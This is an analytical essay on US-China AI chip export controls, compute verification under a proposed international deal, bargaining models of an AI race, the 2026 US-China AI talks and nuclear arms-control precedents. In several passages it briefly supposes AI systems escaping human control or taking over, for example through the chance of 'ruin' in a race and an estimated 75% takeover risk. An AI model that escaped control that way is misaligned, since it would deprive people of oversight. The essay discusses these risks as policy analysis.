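The controls on chipmaking equipment have the most far-reaching effects. Chinese factories can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so they print fine circuits with older machines by exposing each layer several times. Chan reports that this severely reduces the share of working chips and raises the cost of each one. But China can still buy many of the older machines. Feith says that Dutch and Japanese suppliers continue to provide tools, components and servicing, and that American firms ship from offshore.

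The export controls mostly do not cover remote access. The chips that Chinese companies rent may be in South-East Asia, the Middle East or even Virginia. The Biden administration restricted such rentals in its last days, but the Trump administration withdrew that rule and had not replaced it by June 2026.

### American policy from 2025 to the December 2026 hearing

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the earlier limits. According to the Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem*, three Chinese firms had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion, enough to more than double China's stock of the chip. The administration reversed the ban in July. Nvidia told investors in late August that a few Chinese customers had received licences but that it had not yet shipped any H20s under them.

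In December 2025 the administration agreed to let China buy the much stronger H200. A January 2026 rule capped exports of each chip at half of its total US sales and required exporters to certify that the sales would not leave American customers short of chips. CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank that published Egan's report, estimated that the cap would allow almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice what Chinese factories would make that year. The Institute for Progress put the limit at up to a million, or about four times Chinese production.

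None of these H200s had reached China by April 2026. Feith thinks this may be due to Chinese resistance as well as American strictness. Some officials in Beijing may want to force Chinese labs to use Huawei's chips. Other people may be waiting for Blackwell chips, or may already be smuggling or renting better chips.

Meanwhile, the administration was leaving gaps elsewhere in the controls. In May 2025 it stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule that had absorbed older limits on sales to Chinese companies abroad, and did not formally replace the rule. Feith concludes that Chinese subsidiaries in other countries could apparently buy chips that their parent companies could not. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that such sales need a licence. The government was also on course to add fewer names to its export blacklist in 2026 than in any year of the past decade.

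Prosecutors have brought some large smuggling cases. The Cipher Brief reports that a Houston company, Hao Global, and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to a scheme involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. In March 2026 a federal indictment accused a co-founder of Super Micro, one of Nvidia's largest customers, of taking part in a $2.5 billion scheme. Feith says that would be the largest export-control case in American history.

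NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips to China. Testifying to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, he denied that Nvidia had broken export law or knowingly diverted chips. Senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer with a former executive who has reported links to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after Megaspeed blocked some inspections of its shipments, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating.

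Huang said the chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer". If Nvidia loses track of its chips after two or three sales, inspectors using the customer records that Plan A relies on will know who bought the chips first but not who has them now.

The hearing also showed that the controls have support from people who want to restrain AI development as well as from people who want to win a race. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, both want to keep advanced chips out of China. In the opening statements (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), Scott said the race to control machine intelligence will have a winner, while Warren wants to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence".

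Congress may now tighten the rules. The AI Overwatch Act, which would write limits on chip sales into law, has support in both parties. So does the Chip Security Act, which would make chipmakers add technical measures to detect diversion. The committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

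### How far the controls hold China back

Huawei is China's leading maker of AI chips, and American estimates put its output far below Nvidia's. The best-known estimates are in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. McGuire assumes that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even at that rate, the total computing power of its chips would be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That percentage falls while Huawei's output rises because Nvidia's chips are also improving. Feith, citing the same work, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

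The Institute for Progress estimated that in 2026 the American chip industry would produce computing power equal to 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, while Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1 to 2% as much.

These figures cover new production by one company, and Chinese labs also use imported, rented and smuggled chips. The ratio of about 11 to 1 that Anthropic cites is broader because it compares all the compute available to the two countries' AI sectors. It is an outside study's forecast of what tighter controls would achieve.

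Chinese executives say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have made similar complaints. These executives have some reason to exaggerate if they want Washington to sell more chips, but they are also contradicting Chinese officials and state media, who say the controls are futile.

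It is therefore fairly clear that the controls reduce Chinese compute, but less clear how much they hold back Chinese models. Chan points out that Chinese labs have stayed close behind American ones despite the shortage, partly by using their chips more efficiently, and that Chinese start-ups are also short of capital.

### Smuggled chips and the count

Smuggling replaces some of the chips that the controls keep out. Feith's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median of 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. An earlier CNAS working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025) gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred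 thousand.

These ranges are so wide that if China declared 400,000 smuggled chips at the start of an agreement, American analysts couldn't tell whether the declaration was complete or left out a million more.

But Beijing could still declare a smuggled chip and show it to inspectors, even though exporting it broke American law. The chip would count as untracked compute (chips whose location or use the parties to an agreement can't confirm) only if Beijing couldn't find it or chose not to declare it. Smuggling makes both more likely. Some owners will have hidden their purchases from everyone, and a government that wants to cheat can more safely leave out chips if there is no sales record showing that they went to China.

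*AI 2040* projects that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and it describes a scenario in which China hides about 500,000 of them, or one in 400.

The figure of 500,000 chips is also far below 1.5% of the world's stock, which would be 3 million. It is consistent with the estimate that inspectors could track 98.5% of chips only if that estimate refers to China's own stock. Astral Codex Ten describes the 98.5% first as a share of "existing chips" and later as a share of China's. If 500,000 chips are 1.5% of the total, the total is about 33 million, a sixth of the world's stock, which is plausible for China. Any calculation of what inspectors might miss in China should therefore start from China's stock. Rodriguez and Cox report a similar figure of about 99%, but it is the share of AI compute in data centres large enough for governments to declare.

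The table shows what happens if the hidden stock doubles or quadruples while both totals stay the same.

| Hidden in China | World's chips per hidden chip | Share of China's chips tracked |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 400 | 98.5% |
| 1 million | 200 | 97% |
| 2 million | 100 | 94% |

In the scenario, only about half of the world's chips go to AI research and development. The ratio of those chips to the hidden stock starts at 200 to 1 and falls to 50 to 1 when the hidden stock quadruples.

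Larger hidden stocks are quite possible. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled by the end of 2025 is above 500,000, and its upper estimate is more than three times that. Many of those chips will be in data centres that China could easily declare. By 2029, some will have failed or become obsolete, but smugglers will also have had three more years to bring in others.

Kokotajlo answers that a secret project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. That is probably true even at 100 to 1. But a secret project would have time to catch up, because it would not stop at Plan A's ceiling as the open ones do. The AI Futures Project estimates that it would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, but that assumes 500,000 chips.

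Two simple assumptions give very different estimates of how long the secret project would take with 2 million chips. If progress is proportional to the number of chips, four times as many would cut ten years to two and a half, and the plan would fail. If the project instead mostly waits for better published methods, and these halve the compute needed every eight months, as Egan estimated, four times as many chips would save the time of two halvings, or 16 months. The true saving is probably in between. Plan A discourages new algorithms, so each halving would take longer and the extra chips would save more time than Egan's figure implies. But a project four times as large would also use about four times as much electricity and need more staff, so intelligence agencies would have a better chance of finding it.

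### A supply chain inside China

Chips that China makes for itself don't appear in American sales records, and outside estimates of their number vary widely. The Institute for Progress's highest figure for Huawei's 2026 output is more than two and a half times its lowest.

Chan argues that American export controls pushed Chinese policymakers into a national effort to build a nearly complete chip industry. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese company, plans to deliver 500,000 of its own. Chinese foundries aim to raise their output of advanced wafers from 20,000 a year to 100,000 within one or two years. Chinese companies are also developing chipmaking machines, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, although commercial use is probably years away.

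Feith denies that the controls caused this. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable American restrictions, and its drive for self-reliance began long before the chip controls. He thinks selling China more chips would subsidise its industry. The two accounts are compatible on the main point, because a government that already wanted its own chips could still have worked faster to make them after losing access to foreign ones.

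Relaxing the controls doesn't seem to slow China's shift to domestic chips. The decision to allow H200 sales to China was meant to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, but *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found no sign that it was changing China's plans. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) cites a June Bloomberg report that Beijing was preparing a nationwide network of data centres in which at least 80% of the chips would be domestic. In *China's next five-year bet*, the German research institute MERICS likewise expected Beijing to give its chip industry massive support even with powerful American chips available.

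If the controls harmed verification by encouraging Chinese chip production, ending them now would not undo much of that harm. An agreement would need inspectors inside Chinese chip factories with or without the controls.

There may also be more of those factories than the plans assume. Astral Codex Ten says only a few in the world can produce AI chips and names one Chinese company, SMIC. Feith refers to "dozens of fabs" that reportedly make restricted chips for Huawei. These fabs probably differ in what they do and how advanced they are, but inspectors would have to find out which ones mattered before they could be sure of the count.

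### Tracking devices and suspicion of spying

In July 2025, Washington allowed H20 sales to resume. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to access or control a chip. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

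It is hard to know how frightened the regulator really was. A warning about American chips also helps Huawei, and Feith thinks some people in Beijing want to steer Chinese labs towards Huawei anyway. But even if the motive was commercial, China's government has now publicly treated the tracking and remote shutdown of chips as a threat to its security.

Plan A would eventually require chips in declared data centres to carry software that lets either the American or the Chinese government halt their work at any time, according to Astral Codex Ten. Both governments would know about this switch and control it, so it is quite different from a secret American backdoor. It would still be awkward for a Chinese official to recommend a shutdown switch after warning companies about them for several years.

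The Chip Security Act could make Chinese participation in verification more awkward. If Congress passes it before there is any agreement, American enforcement officers will be the first to use chip tracking on a large scale, and Chinese buyers will be their main targets.

Friedman argues that no monitoring system removes the need for trust. Each side would have to trust the monitoring hardware, believe the other's initial declaration of its chips, and trust that the other was not using inspections to gather intelligence. Americans worry about Chinese hardware too. In the testimony where he recommends the Chip Security Act, Feith warns that Chinese power equipment in American data centres could be vulnerable to remote manipulation.

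### Whether scarcity makes chips easier to count

Some of the same facts support the opposite conclusion, that export controls could help Chinese participation. Few companies design advanced AI chips, and the United States or China has strong influence over nearly all the factories that make them. Astral Codex Ten says controlling the supply of new chips would therefore be easy, and that an agreement would only tighten existing restrictions and let both countries take part in the audits. If many countries made advanced chips and anyone could buy them cheaply, a joint register would not be feasible.

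The January 2026 rule shows how export law can create records that inspectors could use. To sell H200s to China, a chipmaker must check who its customers are and prove that they check their own customers. It must also certify the physical security of the chips' destinations, and an independent laboratory must confirm each chip's performance. Astral Codex Ten describes the sales as a mistake but counts these conditions as a substantial part of what Plan A would require.

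However, these records come from permitted sales. A flat ban produces no list of Chinese buyers, and the new rule had produced very few such records by April because no H200s had arrived. The example therefore supports licensing more than it supports denial.

A stronger argument for denial is that there would be fewer chips to hide. Let *S* be the number of AI chips in China and *h* the fraction that inspectors would miss. The number they miss is

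*h* × *S*.

Export controls lower China's chip stock (*S*) and raise the fraction of it that is hidden (*h*). If they halve the stock, China has fewer hidden chips as long as the hidden fraction less than doubles. If they cut the stock to a fifth, the hidden fraction could rise from 1.5% to just under 7.5% and China would still have fewer hidden chips than it would without controls.

That leaves a fair amount of room, but smuggling could use it up. Epoch AI's median estimate is that about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025 had been smuggled in. If even a quarter of those chips stayed off China's list, *h* would be above 8%. Nobody knows what the fraction would be, because it depends on how many smuggled chips Beijing could find and would be willing to show. A weakly enforced ban is the worst combination for an inspector. Better enforcement helps whatever the fraction is, because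 it lowers both the number of chips in China and the share of them that nobody recorded.

Controls on chipmaking equipment do best by this test. They reduce *S* at its source and don't give the owner of a finished chip a new reason to hide it. Their main drawback is that China is learning to build the machines itself. If it succeeds, American and allied suppliers would know less about how much it could produce. But progress is slow, and China has not yet managed to build the most advanced machines.

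An inspector and someone working towards an American lead would disagree most about remote access. Someone who wants a lead would see the remote-access bill that the House has passed as closing an obvious gap. But for an inspector, rented chips are some of the easiest Chinese compute to deal with, because they sit outside China in data centres whose owners can report how many there are and switch them off. *AI 2040* takes the difficult step of building Chinese data centres in Canada to get a similar result.

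Renting chips also complicates verification, because a cloud company may not know who is really using its chips or what they are training, though governments could require it to find out. If Washington closes the rental market without first reducing smuggling, some of the demand will probably move to chips inside China that no American company can count.

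## Does a larger American lead make a deal more likely?

Chip controls also change what each government can expect if they never reach a deal. Some supporters of an American lead think this helps diplomacy, because China will offer more for a deal if its prospects without one are worse. Critics reply that a government confident of winning has little reason to sign one. Bargaining theory shows when each argument holds, and the three meetings between the American and Chinese presidents in 2026 provide a little evidence to compare with the theory.

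### Fallbacks and the bargaining range

Negotiators judge an offer against what they expect to get if the talks fail. Negotiation theory calls this fallback the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA. The bargaining range is the set of deals that leave every party better off than its fallback. Suppose the owner of a car would rather keep it than take less than $8,000, and a buyer can get a similar one elsewhere for $10,000. Any price in between suits both. If the buyer then finds a similar car for $8,500, the range shrinks and the price will probably fall. If the buyer finds one for $7,500, there is no deal because no price suits both.

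If the United States and China don't reach a deal, their fallback is the AI race. Marsh points out that if the race is zero-sum, so that one country's gain is the other's loss, anything that improves the American fallback must worsen the Chinese one.

### A worked example

Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 and that the two countries could divide this value in any proportion. If they race instead, there is a chance *r* that the race ruins everything for both of them, perhaps because people lose control of the AI. If it doesn't, the United States wins with probability *p*, and the loser gets nothing. The fallbacks are

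United States: 100 × (1 − *r*) × *p*

China: 100 × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *p*).

A deal avoids the ruin, so it leaves the full 100 to divide. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Situation | *p* | *r* | US fallback | Chinese fallback | Gain from a deal | US shares that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lead | 0.6 | 0.2 | 48 | 32 | 20 | 48 to 68 |
| Large lead | 0.8 | 0.2 | 64 | 16 | 20 | 64 to 84 |
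| Large lead, safer race | 0.8 | 0.1 | 72 | 18 | 10 | 72 to 82 |

With a small lead, both countries would accept an equal split, because 50 is more than racing is worth to either. With a large lead, the United States would refuse an equal split, because racing is worth 64 to it. A deal is still possible, but only on unequal terms. China would accept 30, for example, because racing is now worth only 16 to it.

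The two fallbacks add up to 100 × (1 − *r*), so the gain from a deal is 100 × *r*, whoever is ahead. A larger lead shifts the bargaining range, while the danger of the race determines its width. In this simple case, a larger lead therefore doesn't make a deal less likely, as long as the terms can change with it. Adjusting the terms may be difficult for AI, since a ceiling or a training cap usually binds both countries equally. Plan A partly avoids this problem by giving the United States 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. If value were proportional to compute, the United States would get about 64% of the two countries' combined share, roughly the least that Washington would accept in the second row.

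The third row is more awkward for people who want a lead first and a deal afterwards. They expect a lead to make the race safer, since the leader can be more careful. But a safer race leaves less to gain from an agreement. Suppose that the two countries would lose 15 between them to inspections, leaked secrets and delay. A deal is then worth making when *r* is 0.2 but not when it is 0.1. This is also why Marsh wants the government to invest early in ways of checking compliance. Less burdensome and more reliable verification widens the range without making either country weaker.

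A lead that reduced the danger could still be worth having, even if it ended all hope of a deal. If *q* is the chance of a deal and *r* is the chance of ruin without one, the overall chance of ruin is (1 − *q*) × *r*. If *q* starts below 50%, halving *r* lowers the overall chance of ruin even if *q* falls to zero. The AI Futures Project gives Plan A a 3 to 15% chance, well below that threshold. The disagreement is then about whether a lead would make the race that much safer.

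American leaders' beliefs about the danger could matter more than the size of the lead. With a 0.8 chance of winning, the United States would accept an equal split if its leaders thought *r* was at least 0.375. Lifland's estimates imply a 75% chance of an AI takeover in an unrestrained race. Leaders who believed that would accept an equal split even if the United States were certain to finish first, because its fallback would be only 25.

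### What the example leaves out

Both governments in the example agree about *p* and *r*, but real governments may not. If American officials give themselves a 70% chance of winning and Chinese officials give themselves 60%, then with *r* at 0.2 they value their fallbacks at 56 and 48. These total 104, so no division of 100 satisfies both. A lead too clear for Beijing to deny would remove the disagreement and restore a bargaining range. This is a good theoretical argument for seeking a lead first, though a trusted way of comparing the two countries' AI would also remove the disagreement.

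The example also assumes that a deal is perfectly safe. If a deal leaves some risk of ruin, the gain falls to the difference between that risk and *r*. The example treats superintelligence as something countries can share, which is easier to imagine for wealth than for military control. It ignores other countries, and the companies that would go on racing each other within each country. It lets China only race or sign, though China could also sabotage American projects. It also assumes that losing is worth zero. A government that considers defeat much worse than that expects less from a race and will accept worse terms to avoid one.

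The most important omission is time. *p* stays the same after the two countries sign, whereas an American lead might keep growing.

### The commitment problem

*Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, asks why states fight at all. War is destructive, so there should usually be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may fail to reach one because each has private information about its strength and a motive to bluff, or because neither can bind itself to keep its word. No court can force a state to honour a treaty, and a state that is growing stronger will want better terms later. Its rival can foresee this and may fight while it still has a chance of winning.

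Suppose the two countries agree to an equal split while the American lead is small. The lead then grows to the size shown in the third row of the table. The United States now has a fallback of 72, so it gains by breaking a deal that gives it 50. China will have to accept new terms, and the most it can get is 28. If Chinese leaders expect this, they are better off racing now, when their fallback is 32, than signing. Washington might sincerely intend to keep the deal but, as with Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference, it has no way to prove that.

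The timing problem in Aschenbrenner's offer therefore starts well before the lead is decisive, because a growing lead gives China a reason to race harder or attack. Fearon was explaining wars, which do great harm to the countries that fight them. Cyberattacks and faster AI development would do a country much less harm, so its government might turn to them sooner.

One remedy is an agreement that stops the balance from shifting. A verified cap on both countries would keep *p* roughly where it was when they signed. The United States could face the same problem if a deal let China catch up, because it would not know what China would demand afterwards.

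### Formal models of technology races

The worked example assumes that a bigger lead makes the race safer. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a reason why it might. In the version with two teams that know each other's abilities, each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the higher score for ability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety is *s*, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A safe victory is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe victory by the other team is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much each team hates to lose.

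Suppose that the leading team is ahead by an amount *d*. The other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to *s* − *d*, and *s* − *d* is also what that gamble is worth. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The second team holds back as long as the gamble isn't worth more than that, so the leader can safely choose

*s* = *d* / *e*,

up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows safety of 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead raises safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. Halving the enmity would have done exactly as much. A government that builds its lead by measures that make its rival more hostile may gain little safety, because both numbers in the fraction rise.

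Later models make the benefit of a lead less certain. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe (2022), models a leading and a lagging state that each trade safety for performance and dislike the other's victory. Hostility again raises the risk, and states may take large risks even though an accident would harm both. A wider gap can let the leader take more care, but the laggard may need to cut more corners to have any chance. If the laggard still has a real prospect of winning, its risk-taking may outweigh the leader's caution.

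*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2023), compares races in which neither side knows how capable either is, races in which each knows only its own capability, and races in which both know everything. Openness can help or harm, depending on what it reveals. Rivals who learn that they are nearly level have more reason to cut corners, while a state that learns it is far ahead has less. This complicates most coordination roadmaps, which begin with governments showing each other their progress. That step would be most reassuring if the gap turned out to be large, or if limits on training followed soon after.

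These models describe how states behave while they race. They help to estimate *r*, but they don't include a negotiation, so they can't show by themselves whether a larger lead would get China to sign.

### The 2026 talks

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit by an American president in nine years. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" along with several trade and security items. According to Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the two governments meant different things by stability, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine. Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and expected later meetings to manage tensions without resolving them. On AI, the visit mainly prepared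 for further talks. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said it had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue, while the introduction to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

Official talks on AI between the US and China began in September, during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline. Bessent wanted the two countries to reach a shared understanding of the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups, according to now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

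The presidents approved both ideas when they met in Washington on 24 September. The dialogue was to hold its next session by November. But in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the new channel, or what each government would tell the other. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

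In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened chip controls. The new rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). It is also meant to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely.

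Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the rule came out. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, in China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for coordination on safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military AI. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

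It is unclear whether the dialogue's November session took place. Bessent's remarks to the press after Shenzhen were about the military understanding, and the Chinese account of the summit mentions no separate session on AI. On 24 November, Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. Abiri considers the incident channel a good first step but points out that it works only after something has gone wrong. Next, he wants the two countries to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

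### What each government asked for

Washington wanted help with a few shared dangers and no limits on its own companies. Before the September summit, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported the dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance". Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The day after the summit, Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks.

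Beijing asked for more cooperation on safety, a larger role for the United Nations, and an end to what it considers abuse of export controls. In September its foreign ministry said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China also wanted to keep talking directly to the United States. A UN process would give China the support of many other countries, while in direct talks it faces a stronger rival alone.

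China's response to the November chip rule was much sharper. The foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. It threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

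In the terms of the worked example, looser export controls would be a concession to Beijing in the negotiations and would also raise China's chance of winning if the negotiations failed. Washington has reason to refuse because looser controls would lower its own chance. None of the Chinese statements offers what a coordination roadmap would need in return, such as inspections of Chinese data centres or a limit on training.

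### Whether the talks support either view

If a larger American lead makes China more willing to negotiate, Beijing should offer more as it falls behind. If it makes Washington less interested in a deal, American officials should become more reluctant to accept limits. The 2026 talks don't clearly support either prediction, even though Xi asked for cooperation and Trump rejected regulation. China's preference for UN governance doesn't depend on how far ahead American models are, and Trump had long opposed guardrails.

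Some Chinese commentators said in the summer that Washington had asked for the AI talks because it feared losing the race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026). State media have an obvious reason to say this, but it is consistent with the worked example, in which the leader becomes more willing to accept equal terms as its chance of winning falls. Berkowitz also sees the September pact as an admission that the two countries are serious competitors.

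The timing doesn't show whether a larger American lead makes a deal more likely. Published estimates of the lead were small in early October and much larger by late November, but part of the change came from a revised test. The talks produced a dialogue and a hotline in September and a general statement about military AI in November, none of which limits how fast either country may develop AI. Both governments could accept such measures in every row of the table, so we can infer almost nothing from their agreement about where the bargaining range lies.

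Other issues influenced the meetings. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the presidents discussed farm exports and Iran, and that a trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. A consultant Ng interviewed thought both sides might prefer to start with easier subjects than AI and chips. Since the AI talks grew out of the trade negotiations, either side may concede on one subject to gain something on another.

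The November chip rule angered Beijing, but three days later Xi still met Trump and called for more coordination on AI safety. New controls therefore don't automatically end talks. Admitting inspectors would be a far larger concession than attending a summit, though, and new controls might still make China refuse.

An offer that included a substantial concession would be stronger evidence. If Beijing responded to a growing American lead by listing its data centres or accepting unequal terms, that would support those who want a lead before a deal. If Washington rejected terms it had earlier been willing to accept, critics of that approach would have the better case. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

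## Did nuclear arms control come from monopoly or from rough parity?

The AI talks are too recent to show how a lead affects a deal, but nuclear arms control has an eighty-year history. The United States began with a monopoly on the bomb, held a large lead into the 1960s, and then had to accept rough parity, in which neither side has an advantage it could use to win. It negotiated with Moscow in all three periods. The early talks should have achieved the most if a lead persuades rivals to negotiate, whereas the agreements should have come later if rivals sign only as equals.

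Most of them did come later, but Washington and Moscow signed two important treaties while the American lead was still large.

| Year | Proposal or treaty | Nuclear balance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan | American monopoly; about 100 US bombs by the end of 1948, no Soviet bomb until 1949 | Moscow refused |
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | US ahead by roughly ten to one | Ended all tests except underground ones |
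| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | US stockpile just past its peak of 31,255 warheads; Soviet missile force growing fast | Most other countries gave up the right to build a bomb |
| 1972 | SALT I and the ABM Treaty | 1,710 American missiles to about 2,350 Soviet; about 5,900 American warheads to 3,700 Soviet | Froze missile numbers; nearly ended missile defence |
| 1979 | SALT II | Equal limits | The US Senate never approved it, but both sides largely kept to it until 1986 |
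| 1987 | INF Treaty | Over 70,000 warheads worldwide, more than half of them Soviet | Eliminated medium-range missiles based on land |
| 1991 | START | 22,217 US warheads in 1989; Soviet economy failing | First deep cuts in long-range weapons, to equal limits |
| 2026 | End of New START | Equal limits of 1,550 deployed warheads | Expired with no replacement |

The 1972 figures cover only long-range missiles and their warheads, while those for the 1980s cover warheads of every kind, so the table gives only a rough idea of who was ahead.

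### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

In March 1946 a group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer gave the US State Department a plan for controlling atomic energy, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. According to *The failed plan to centralize the nukes*, a recent essay, the group thought inspectors alone could not stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It wanted an international authority to take over the world's whole supply of uranium and thorium, from the mines onward. The United States would give up its bombs once those controls were working. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to prepare a version for the United Nations. Baruch presented it on 14 June and told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005).

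Much of the dispute that followed was about which step should come first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to foreign inspectors while the United States kept its arsenal and promised to dismantle it later. Moscow would therefore have revealed its nuclear sites before it knew whether Washington would disarm. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments ban and destroy nuclear weapons before setting up controls. Washington would then have given up its bombs before it could check whether Moscow was secretly building some. Neither government could bind itself to take the second step, which is a commitment problem. According to the essay, the haggling lasted until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

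The American monopoly was also weaker than it sounds. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) reports that a 39-man crew needed more than two days to assemble one of the bombs in the 1948 stockpile, and only the largest bombers could carry it. Truman would not tell military planners exactly how many bombs existed, so some of their war plans had far more targets than the country had weapons. When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, American military leaders discovered that they were unprepared to use the monopoly for either military or political purposes.

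Stalin's government could also see that the monopoly would end. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* describes Soviet scientists as already working hard on a bomb that Moscow had no interest in giving up. A country that expects to catch up within a few years has good reason to stall. The Baruch Plan's failure is therefore strong evidence that a temporary monopoly doesn't produce a deal, but it is weaker evidence about a monopoly that the weaker side believes will last.

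It is also uncertain how much either government wanted the plan to succeed. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude from these years that radical schemes can win broad support, but this support can be "tenuous and cynical".

### Two treaties signed while America was ahead

Public fear of radioactive fallout made a ban on nuclear tests popular in the 1950s, and Moscow proposed one in 1955. Washington and Moscow took eight more years to agree, and by then the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, quotes Richard Nixon's recollection that the United States had a ten-to-one advantage during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

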